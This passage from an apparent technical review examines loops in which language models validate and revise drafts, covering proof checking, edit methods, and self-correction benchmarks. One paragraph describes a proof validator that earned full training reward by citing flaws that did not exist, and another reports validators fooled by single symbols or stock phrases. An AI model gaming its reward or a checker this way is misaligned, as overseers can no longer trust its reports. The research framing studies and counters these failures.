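A validator's ability matters as well as its model family. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on checking difficult mathematics step by step and found that Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in the work of stronger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were better validators, but they too found errors more easily in Claude's solutions than in those of the stronger models. A cheap validator that works well today may therefore stop working when the builder upgrades the generator.

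Published error rates for model validators vary too much to be relied on for a different validator or setting. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such rates, cites one validator that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a standard mathematics test. Another, in a different setting, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Some validators are also easy to fool. Single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

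How much a second model can help depends on the type of task. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, validation helped most with logic puzzles and mathematics. It helped less with factual questions, because checking a fact requires much the same knowledge as stating it.

A precise validator can still fail if its reports have no effect. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, 2026) compared two arrangements of models on olympiad problems. In one, a dedicated reviewer sent its criticisms to a separate advice field. In the other, the models discussed a shared solution and approved it together. The reviewer's criticisms were right 86% of the time, compared with 64% in the discussion, but its correct criticisms were much less likely to change the solution that went forward, and the discussion repaired more errors. A builder can detect this failure by counting how many correct reports lead to a change.

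### Feedback from outside the model

Kamoi and colleagues concluded from their survey that models can usually revise well when the feedback is reliable, and that producing such feedback is the hard part. They describe three situations in which a loop has a good chance of getting reliable feedback.

In the first case, checking is much easier than writing. A request for politicians born in New York produces a list, and the validator can check each name separately. Similarly, if a puzzle asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, anyone can evaluate the proposed answer. Even intrinsic self-correction can work here. In the second case, a dependable tool exists, as it does for program code. In the third case, the draft makes new information available. For example, a draft that names a court case supplies a search query that the original question did not.

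A correction loop that improves answers by using outside information may still be unnecessary. Some of the surveyed systems gave a search engine to the correction stage but not to the generator. Giving it to the generator as well might have prevented the same errors. Likewise, a sales loop in which only the validator sees the spreadsheet would correct many figures that the generator could have got right with the same spreadsheet. Kamoi and colleagues regard running code as a fairer test, because a generator can't easily use an interpreter to improve a program before writing a first version.

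Running the code gives specific feedback, such as which test failed and what error appeared. But tests check only the cases they contain, which is how the flawed patches described earlier could pass.

*Catch It Where It Happens* uses a program to check a model's mathematics while the model is still writing. The system picks completed equations out of the text and passes them to SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics. SymPy substitutes numbers for the variables and compares the two sides. If they differ, the system deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty equation, adds a short note that the two sides do not match, and lets the model continue. The note never contains the right answer. The system intervenes at most three times per problem.

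Across 2,700 problems, accuracy rose for three small and medium-sized open-weight models: from 62.4% to 68.0% for the best, from 45.2% to 48.2% for the second and from 23.4% to 24.8% for the weakest. The models generated 6 to 7% more text. Depending on the model, the check found a faulty equation in 22 to 72% of the answers that were wrong without it. Of those answers, 21 to 51% came out right in the run with corrections. Some would have come out right on any second attempt, so these percentages overstate the check's effect.

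An answer can contain a faulty equation and still be correct. The check flagged more than half of the best model's answers, though only 38% of its unassisted answers were wrong. At least 15% of all its unassisted answers therefore contained a flagged equation but ended correctly. In some cases the model had presumably noticed the mistake and recovered. In others the check may have been wrong, since it ignores context and can reject an equation that holds only under the conditions of the problem.

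The check also has no access to the question. If a model misreads the problem, chooses a method that cannot work or starts from a false premise, every equation that follows can still be valid. A program that adds up the sales figures has the same weakness, because it would approve a correct total of first-quarter sales in a summary of the second quarter.

### Loops that write mathematical proofs

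Competition mathematics provides the strongest case for validator-and-adjuster loops. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants must prove their answers, so a correct guess earns little credit and graders look for gaps in the argument. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a loop that solved five of that year's six problems with each of three models. Without the loop, but with another method of improving their answers, the models' reported accuracy was 38.1% for GPT-5, 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21.4% for Grok-4. The comparison changes the whole procedure at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the validator.

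DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a validator for proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Mathematicians first graded model-written proofs as complete, nearly complete or fundamentally flawed. The training then rewarded the validator for matching those grades. But the validator could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while citing a flaw that didn't exist.

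Shao and colleagues closed it with a second validator, which judged whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade. After they added its judgment to the reward, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no loss of grading accuracy. These quality scores came from the second validator itself, so they are not independent. Even so, the problem is the same as in the sales example, where a correct rejection comes with a useless report.

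When the model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate validator easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore also rewarded the generator during training for assessing its own proofs accurately. The finished model served as both generator and validator. For each problem, it generated 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results and credited it with solving five of six problems from IMO 2025 and scoring 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition.

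*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of what the validator contributes. Official graders gave the NVIDIA system it describes 30 of 42 points at IMO 2026, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The system used three versions of one model and accepted a proof only if two of them approved it in all 16 of their separate judgments. If it accepted none, it revised the highest-ranked proofs using the critiques.

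They tested several acceptance rules on 300 proofs from a development set, with a jury of three models from other companies deciding which proofs were right:

| Validator | Approvals required | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Version trained by reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Version trained on worked examples | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
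| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The system used the rule that rejected 81.3% of right proofs. With that rate, a loop that revised each draft once and kept the result would do constant harm. Here a false acceptance ends the search with a bad proof, while a false rejection mostly costs time. The rejected proof stays in the pool with its high score, and the system can still submit it if nothing better appears. Loops that keep the original draft can afford a much stricter validator than loops that overwrite it. (The test set contained many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the percentages would differ for ordinary ones.)

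Adding a validator helped only when it made different mistakes from the existing one. The validator trained on worked examples accepted eight wrong proofs. The validator trained by reinforcement learning rejected six of those, but the general validator rejected only two.

On the 30 development problems, the system had accepted proofs for 13 after the first round and 24 after the third. In a separate test, increasing one version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the number of accepted problems only from 13 to 14. These results suggest that critiques and revision helped in a way that more first attempts would not have, but the tests used different acceptance rules and amounts of computation, so they can't show exactly how much.

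Unanimous approval did not rule out serious errors. Of the 25 development proofs that the panel accepted, the jury gave 23 full marks and one nearly full marks. The remaining proof scored zero because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument. All three versions had approved it in every judgment, so requiring more votes from them would not have caught the error.

At the competition, the system's internal scores and the outside jury's scores both totaled about 32 points, compared with the official 30. The excess came entirely from two problems on which the official graders awarded one point each. The jury's models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave undeserved credit to the same proofs that NVIDIA's models did.

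### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker does not rely on a model's judgment. Most of these systems use Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which every step must follow from stated rules. If a step does not, Lean reports where the proof failed and why. According to *OProver* (2026), these reports make failed proofs useful for revision, and several recent systems feed Lean's error messages back to the model that wrote the proof. Moshkov and colleagues note that systems combining language models with formal methods reached silver-medal level at the IMO in 2024, a year before systems working in ordinary language reached gold.

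Lean can confirm that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the theorem someone meant to prove. A translation that drops a condition may turn a hard theorem into an easy one with a valid proof. *ProofBridge* (2025), which translates ordinary proofs into Lean, therefore uses two validators. Lean checks the proof, and a language model judges whether the formal theorem matches the original. If either check fails, the system starts a repair. The second check is uncertain because a model makes it, although comparing two statements may be easier than checking a whole proof.

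Lean can also reject sound mathematics because the formal version contains a syntax error. *LeanPRM* (2026) addresses this problem while building training data for a validator of ordinary-language proofs. A model writes each step in both words and Lean, and the result of checking the Lean version becomes the label for the version in words. When a proof fails, a further stage determines whether the error is in the mathematics or only in the syntax. It fixes syntax errors and runs the check again. Of the flawed proofs, it keeps only those whose first failure is mathematical.

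This process produced 10,634 labelled proofs without requiring people to grade every step. The validator trained on them reads ordinary language and does not need Lean at run time, so it can check proofs that nobody has formalised. However, its verdicts are predictions, so a builder has to measure its false acceptances and false rejections.

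## Making the change without adding errors

After the validator flags an error, the adjuster has to correct it and leave everything else unchanged. In the sales summary, it corrected the total but also changed the date. Success in fixing the error depends on what information the adjuster has about it, while the risk of unwanted changes depends mostly on how much of the surrounding text the adjuster can rewrite.

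### What happens when a model changes its answer

In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) tested five models on mathematics and science questions and counted how often a changed answer was right. Some runs used self-correction with a single review, and others used debates in which three copies of a model read one another's answers and revised their own. Across the 14 combinations of model, question set and method analysed, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

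"Detection" in the title means only that a program found a difference between the old answer and the new one. Nobody checked whether the model had noticed a mistake. A change counted even if the model had redone a calculation and made an error, or had written 37.7 in place of 12π. So the paper's detection rate measures how often answers changed, and is weak evidence of how well a validator finds errors.

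A wrong new answer may replace another wrong answer (a miscorrection) or a right one, and only replacing a right one lowers accuracy. Nilayam and colleagues group both cases together, on the grounds that changes to right answers make up less than 2% of all changes.

Their own results contradict that figure. GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and changed 126 of them over three runs. Of the new answers, 43 were right. If less than 2% of the changes had affected right answers, the model would have spoiled at most two, and accuracy would have risen by about seven points. In fact it fell by two, from 66.5% to 64.5%. For that to happen, the pass must have spoiled about 12 more answers than it corrected, which gives roughly this breakdown:

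| Change | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 43 |
| Right to wrong | about 55 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | about 28 |

Changes to right answers were therefore about 44% of the total. The counts leave out unreadable answers, which could raise or lower the estimate by a dozen or so, but not bring it down to two. Llama-3.2-1B shows the same problem on grade-school word problems. About 11% of its changes under self-correction were corrections, and accuracy fell by ten points, so it must have spoiled more answers than it corrected.

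GPT-4.1's repairs were fairly good, but the pass failed because the model also changed so many right answers. When it changed a wrong answer, it reached the right one about 61% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the other three options. In the paired count, the correction rate was about 22% and the corruption rate about 14%. At that starting accuracy, a pass with a 14% corruption rate needs a correction rate of about 28% to keep accuracy from falling. Protecting the right answers would have done more than improving the adjuster, though a builder who read only that 66% of the changed answers were wrong might try to improve the adjuster instead.

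Nilayam and colleagues also predict that extra agents or passes cannot raise accuracy as long as most changed answers are wrong. This doesn't follow, because a miscorrection replaces one wrong answer with another and so doesn't change accuracy. In the debates on AIME, a set of competition math problems, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. They suggest that voting among the copies explains the gain, most of which came in the first exchange.

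Models differ in how readily they change an answer. Under self-correction, GPT-4.1 changed 10.2% of its answers to hard mathematics problems and 21.7% on GPQA Diamond. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its extended reasoning switched off, changed 1.2% and 5.2%. Gemini's initial accuracy in the debate runs was only slightly higher than GPT-4.1's, so better first answers don't explain the gap. Swapping one adjuster for another can multiply the number of changes even if the validator and the prompt stay the same.

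### Revision or a second attempt

A model can change an answer without finding anything wrong with it. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that models mostly answer the question again with the draft in view, and that people revise differently.

Five models and a group of paid, non-expert human annotators did the same two-pass task. Each first answered a question alone, then saw it again with an earlier answer, which they could keep or change. In the first of three kinds of question, they read a film review and estimated the reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. In the second, a multiple-choice mathematics task, they chose which of four lines of reasoning best explained a given answer. In the third, they answered questions about the order of events in a short text.

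The table gives results for the first and second passes. The film score is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between estimated and actual ratings, so a lower number is better.

| | Film ratings (error) | Multiple-choice mathematics (accuracy) | Order of events (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
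| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| Average person | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

Revision made every model's film ratings worse, increasing the error by 5% for Mistral and 29% for Claude. The models' results on mathematics barely changed. People improved on all three tasks, though their first film ratings were less accurate than the models' and so had more room to improve. Even after revising, the average person was further from the real ratings than four of the five models had been on their first attempt.

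Over ten runs, Tao and colleagues also compared revision with an independent second attempt, which many studies of self-correction leave out. On mathematics, revising and starting over gave statistically indistinguishable results for four models, and Claude did slightly worse when it revised. On film ratings, all five models did significantly worse when they revised. They write that revision never significantly beat a fresh attempt, but their table contains an exception. On questions about the order of events, Claude scored 54.8% when it revised and 53.0% when it started over.

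Their explanation comes from information theory. A model writes its draft from the question and its own knowledge, so the draft contains no information about the right answer that was not already available. Rereading it therefore cannot reduce the uncertainty about the answer. To measure this, they estimate the probability of the right answer from ten runs before the revision (q₁) and after it (q₂), and define the gain in bits as

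gain = log₂(q₂ / q₁)

If the right answer appears in five of ten runs before revision and six after, the gain is 0.26 bits. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this measure restates the change in accuracy on another scale and isn't separate evidence.

The premise is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. A model may not use all the information in the question on its first attempt, and a second pass can catch what it missed. This presumably explains the large gains that Stav and colleagues found on puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. The human results are a more direct objection, because the people revising their own answers also had no new information and still improved. Lack of new information makes revision difficult, but it can't be the whole reason the models failed.

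The instructions were partly responsible for the loss of accuracy. The second prompt presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, asked the model to agree or disagree, and told it not to simply copy the explanation. When Tao and colleagues asked for a change only if the model could identify a specific error, the model revised far fewer film ratings and lost less accuracy, though it still lost some. That wording is easy to adopt. The study's main models are old, but two newer ones, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, also lost 0.4 and 1.1 points of accuracy, respectively, on the mathematics task with the original instructions.

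### When the adjuster knows which answer is wrong

A perfect validator would solve only part of the problem. In another experiment on the mathematics questions, Tao and colleagues told each model whether its first answer was right or wrong, without giving the right answer. When they said it was right, the models kept it in at least 97% of cases. When they said it was wrong, the share that the models corrected varied widely:

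| Model | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |

Each question had four options, so a model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the rest would have been right 33.3% of the time. Llama and Mistral did much worse. Tao and colleagues suggest that a verdict alone often fails to change a confident wrong answer, which resembles the revision inertia that Tanveer observed. Every model was still more accurate than with unaided revision, by 1.1 to 7.4 points. For the weaker models, much of that gain came from not changing right answers.

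Even without a verdict, the models could identify doubtful answers to some extent on the mathematics task, where they changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. On film ratings the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6, so their revisions barely targeted the worse estimates. An outside verdict adds more on tasks like film ratings, but on both kinds of task the adjuster also needs information about what is wrong with the answer.

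Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave the adjuster a narrower task. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally, to predict when Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, was about to get a three-digit addition wrong. They then applied the probe to word problems that the model solved by writing each step as an equation.

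The probe flagged 200 of 685 steps. Of the 200, 178 were wrong and 22 were right. After each flagged step, the researchers inserted a short message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step", followed by the same equation up to the equals sign. The model had to supply only the result, so it could not rewrite the rest of the solution.

With the best wording, it corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and kept all 22 right ones. When told more insistently that the step was wrong, it corrected only 16 and spoiled one right step. With a more detailed message, it corrected 11.

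This is some evidence that a narrow request can protect right answers, but with no failures in only 22 cases, the true corruption rate could still be as high as about 13%. The repair rate is poor, and a calculator would have fixed all of these sums. Pinpointing the error did not help much when the adjuster was a small model repeating the addition it had just got wrong. A validator that can compute the right value should pass it to the adjuster, which then only has to put it in the right place.

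### Damage to the rest of the document

An adjuster can add errors even when the draft needs no repair. Llama 3.2, for example, broke working programs when Reitich had it revise them. Longer documents give the adjuster more to break. Laban and colleagues measured this damage with round trips, which are pairs of opposite instructions, so they didn't have to write a correct version of every edited document. They gave the model each instruction in a separate session so that it couldn't copy the original from an earlier message.

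The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, including ledgers, recipes, subtitles and music notation. For each kind, a program breaks the document into its parts and compares them with the original. In a recipe, reordering the ingredients doesn't affect the score, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers it sharply. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models over ten round trips, or 20 edits.

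The best models preserved most of the content over a single round trip but lost far more over ten:

| | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |

On average across all 19 models, about half the content was gone by the end. The results after two edits are a closer comparison for a loop that makes one correction. But the scores don't isolate damage to text that should have stayed the same, because they also fall when a model does the requested task badly, for example by splitting a ledger into the wrong categories and then being unable to reassemble it.

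Most of the loss came from a few large failures. At least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more in 38% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in half of runs with Claude Opus 4.6. Documents often stayed nearly intact in the other round trips, which makes an adjuster easy to overrate. Gemini had a failure of that size in 6.5% of first round trips, so a builder who tried it once on each of ten documents would have about an even chance of seeing none.

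Weaker models mostly lost content by deleting it, while the strongest ones tended to keep items but introduce errors in them. Comparing the number of ledger entries before and after the edit would therefore catch a weak model's typical mistake but not a strong model's.

Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98% for preserving the files through all 20 edits. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 kinds of document. Good results on code therefore don't reliably predict how well an adjuster will edit an earnings statement.

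The amount of text in the prompt also mattered. GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process) and 59.9% of documents ten times as long. The prompt in the main test also included related files that the task did not require, and removing them raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving an adjuster only the relevant passage and its source removes text that could cause errors, but the adjuster may then miss a statement elsewhere that depends on the correction.

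Laban and colleagues tested whether these models did badly because they had to write out the whole document every time. They gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse, losing a further six points on average, and GPT-5.4 lost three. The tools allowed local edits but did not require them, and the models still wrote files out directly more often than they used code. They also had to process two to five times as much input. Laban and colleagues describe their setup as basic, so a better one might help.

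No validator inspected these edits, so the results show how much damage a validator would have to catch, not how much would remain after a finished loop. The results also reflect models available in early 2026. Laban and colleagues report that GPT models improved rapidly, from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months apart.

### Rewrites, patches and edits by a program

In their tool experiment, the models could choose how to edit. Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, compared specific methods on a much simpler job, changing one value in a configuration file. The files control Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers, and a typical change raises the memory limit of one service. A misplaced edit can disrupt a different service.

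The model can write out the whole file with the change included, or it can write a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add, along with line numbers and sometimes neighbouring lines to show where they go. A separate program then applies the patch. In Davineni's own method, a program receives the name of the service, the field and the new value, finds the exact characters that hold the old value, and replaces only those.

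The test included 83 changes, each repeated five times. This table shows how often each method made the requested change and no other:

| Method | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model rewrites the whole file | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| Model writes a patch, strict matching | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Patch with up to two retries | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| Program replaces the value | 100% | 100% |

The accuracy of rewrites depended heavily on the model. Gemini, the smaller model, changed other parts of the file almost every time, and its versions differed from the original by an average of 921 lines. Claude usually changed only the right line, but its ten failures were spread over six tasks that it completed correctly on other attempts, so one successful trial would not have shown that it could do a task reliably. A rewrite also took about 9,300 output tokens to change a single value.

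An early version of the test capped output at 4,000 tokens, which cut off Claude's rewrites and made them seem to succeed only 2.4% of the time. Davineni found the fault and raised the cap. Anyone comparing edit methods should check for this, because a low cap cuts off full rewrites but not short patches.

The patches failed for a less obvious reason. Their content was mostly right, but the line numbers were wrong, and a strict program rejects a patch that does not match the file exactly. Davineni collected 415 of Claude's patches and applied them again with more tolerant programs:

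| How the program places the patch | Correct | Wrong, with no warning | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 2.7% | 0% | 97.3% |
| Unique match of the content, ignoring line numbers | 67.5% | 0% | 32.5% |
| GNU patch, a standard tool, set to accept loose matches | 82.4% | 14.0% | 3.6% |
| GNU patch, also ignoring spaces | 76.1% | 20.2% | 3.6% |

The most tolerant settings accepted nearly every patch but put many changes in the wrong place. Several services can contain the same line, such as the same processor limit, so a patch meant for one can fit another equally well, and the file still looks valid afterwards. Ignoring line numbers but requiring a unique match avoided this problem, though it rejected about a third of the patches. This is usually preferable in an automatic loop, because the loop can retry a rejected patch but does not detect a misplaced one.

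The program's edits scored perfectly, but the model contributed nothing in that condition because Davineni gave the program the correct service, field and value directly. In a real loop, a model would have to supply all three, and if it named the wrong service, the program would change the wrong value without warning. The result shows only that the program can reliably apply a correct instruction, since the test did not measure how often a model would write one.

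The sample was also narrow, since about 80 of the 83 changes were in the same file. In a separate test, the program correctly refused to edit when the target was missing, ambiguous or unreadable. But with aliases, which let one entry reuse the value of another, it edited the original entry when it should have refused.

### Keeping the edit inside the flagged text

Ordinary prose has no named fields, but the adjuster can submit a replacement for one passage instead of a new document. For the sales summary, it would submit the old passage, "total of $110,500", and the new one, "total of $100,500". A program checks that the old passage appears exactly once, as in RINI, and swaps in the new one. The date cannot change from March to April, because the model never writes it. If the old passage appears twice, the program should reject the request and require a longer passage that identifies the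 place.

Correcting text without adding errors only works if something has located the error first. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for correcting speech transcripts that includes this step. When simply asked to correct a transcript, the language model sometimes continued the speaker's story, repaired grammar that the speaker had really used, or returned nothing. In the system, the model first decides whether the transcript contains an error. If it finds none, the transcript stays as it is. Otherwise, the model names the suspect word, works out its pronunciation, lists similar-sounding words and picks one. In "wanted to bread a new generation of bakers", it replaces "bread" with "breed". If the correction fails a final check of its format and reasoning, the system returns the original transcript.

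With GPT-4o, this reduced the share of wrong characters in one Chinese collection from 5.17% to 4.06%. Within that total, wrong substitutions fell from 4.95% to 3.56%, but missing characters rose from 0.13% to 0.32% and extra ones from 0.09% to 0.18%. The model still wrote out the whole sentence after choosing the word. A program that inserted only the chosen word might have prevented some of the omissions.

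When the adjuster has to rephrase a full sentence, a simple replacement is too restrictive. The loop can then let the adjuster write freely and have a program compare the result with the draft. The program can either reject any revision that changes text outside the flagged sentence, or paste the new version of that sentence into the original draft and discard the other changes. The comparison also provides an independent record for checking the change log.

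Neither method protects the flagged text itself, so if the validator wrongly rejects a correct figure, the adjuster can still replace it with a wrong one. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, notes that a revision can change the intended meaning of a text even when the evidence supports it. For example, if the summary compares sales with an April forecast, an adjuster that checks the forecast against the spreadsheet might replace it with the actual figure, which would be accurate but would remove the comparison.

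A strict limit can also block necessary follow-on changes, such as updating a percentage that depends on the corrected total. The adjuster could request further replacements, each with a reason that links it to the original error, and the program could apply only those the validator approves. Asking explicitly which other statements depend on the corrected value may also help, since Kikuta's models failed most often by missing such edits.

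Some errors can't be fixed with local edits. If the generator summarised the first quarter instead of the second, nearly every figure has to change, and a long list of replacements would be harder to check than a new summary. In that case the loop should send the task back to the generator, treat the result as a new first draft, and check every figure and date in it.

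## Re-checking the loop's own changes

When the adjuster changed 28 March to 28 April, it introduced an error that the validator's report could not have included, because the report covered the earlier draft. The re-check is meant to catch such errors. In the simplest loops, it is another call to the model that made the change, often in the same conversation, so its success depends on how well a model can judge text it has just written.

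Suppose a loop adjusts 200 documents and adds a new error to 20 of them. With no re-check, 10% of the accepted documents contain a new error. If a re-check catches 35% of these errors and raises no false alarms, 13 of the 193 accepted documents contain one, or 6.7%. If it catches 70%, 6 of the 186 accepted documents do, or 3.2%.

Self-review can also reject correct work, as Gemini did with 35% of its own correct answers in Tanveer's study. At that rate, 63 of the 180 sound documents would go back to the adjuster. If the adjuster again added an error to one document in ten, it would create about six new errors, nearly as many as the weaker re-check had caught.

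### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it does not know the right answer, or because it knows the answer but does not use it. To separate these causes, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. When its own reply began with "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, one model ended the reply there without comment. When the same sentence was in the user's message, the model replied that the answer was 2.

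The benchmark has three sets of questions. The easiest contains 286 trivial ones, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or reversed. For the next, GPT-4.1 inserted reasoning errors into 1,313 solutions to grade-school word problems. The hardest consists of 448 mathematical solutions in which language models had made real mistakes. Tsui scored a reply as correct if it reached the right final answer, and defined the blind-spot rate as

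blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A rate of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and a rate of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, answered 99.7% of the trivial questions correctly when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in the model's own reply, a blind spot of 57%.

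Across 14 open-weight models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Their average accuracy was as follows:

| | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Solutions with real model errors | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

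The closed models Tsui could test did somewhat better, with average blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Four open-weight models averaged 62.8% on logic puzzles and tracking shuffled objects, so the effect is not limited to mathematics.

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, had small or negative blind spots. Qwen3-32B can run with its reasoning mode on or off. When its reply already contained an error, it reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with the mode off and 89.4% with it on.

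When Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the error (last column of the table), the average blind spot fell by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B rose from 4.5% to 79.3% after "Wait". The models evidently had much of the ability needed to correct the errors but did not use it without the added word.

### What the blind spot measures

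The 64.5% was measured with the error in the model's own reply, which the model continued writing without being asked to check anything. A re-check normally asks the model to check, and does so in a new turn, so the 64.5% isn't the share of errors it would miss. The other condition also gave the model a new turn, in which it could ignore the wrong answer and solve the problem afresh. Tsui acknowledges that the position of the turn and the apparent author changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

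The results on natural errors are more relevant to a builder. Tsui took mistakes that small Qwen and Llama models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the errors. The remaining problems may have been too hard for these models wherever the error appeared. Presenting a model's work as someone else's therefore helps it correct some of its natural errors, but far fewer than a builder might expect from the headline rate.

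Every item in the benchmark used for the "Wait" result contains an error, so the experiment can't measure how often the same cue would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Zhang found that more forceful instructions to switch answers added more errors than corrections, so anyone who adds such a cue to a re-check should also test it on documents without errors.

Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. People who write example answers for models usually write polished ones that don't show a mistake being corrected. In the ordinary training datasets Tsui examined, the median example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170 of these words.

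To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those reasoning collections. The blind spot fell by 76%. On the grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's reply, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when it was in the user's message. That fall also lowers the blind-spot rate, so the 76% figure slightly overstates the benefit of training.

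In another experiment, Tsui left the text and the training unchanged, measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two positions of the error, and shifted the activity towards its state for text from a user. This raised Llama's accuracy on the grade-school problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. The position of the text therefore affects whether this model corrects it, whatever the role of the training data.

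### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion from a similar experiment in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then altered the passage, for example by moving a decimal point or changing multiplication to division, and the original model continued as if it had written the altered version. The table compares each original model's accuracy with and without the alteration.

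| | Grade-school problems, unaltered | Altered | Competition problems, unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
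| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

Silver and colleagues describe this as robust self-correction. DeepSeek-R1 did recover almost completely, but Llama 3.3 70B lost more than half of its right answers to grade-school problems, and the three smallest models lost nearly all of theirs. Tsui asks how much worse models do when an error is in their own reply, while Silver and colleagues ask whether models ever recover from one. Both find that reasoning models usually recover and ordinary models often don't.

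Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the alterations may have been unusually easy to notice. In one problem, a worker's overtime rate is 1.2 times her normal pay, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama continued with 1.5, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected itself. The model could look up the right number in the question, but a re-check in the sales loop has that advantage only if its prompt includes the spreadsheet.

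QwQ also recovered more often when it had written the altered opening passage itself. On the grade-school problems, it reached the right answer in 66.4% of those cases, compared with 24.0% when another model had written the passage. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's self-checking depends on the style of writing it learned in training. A loop that asks such a model to continue a terse document it didn't write may lose much of the benefit of the model's reasoning.

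### Whether training solves the problem

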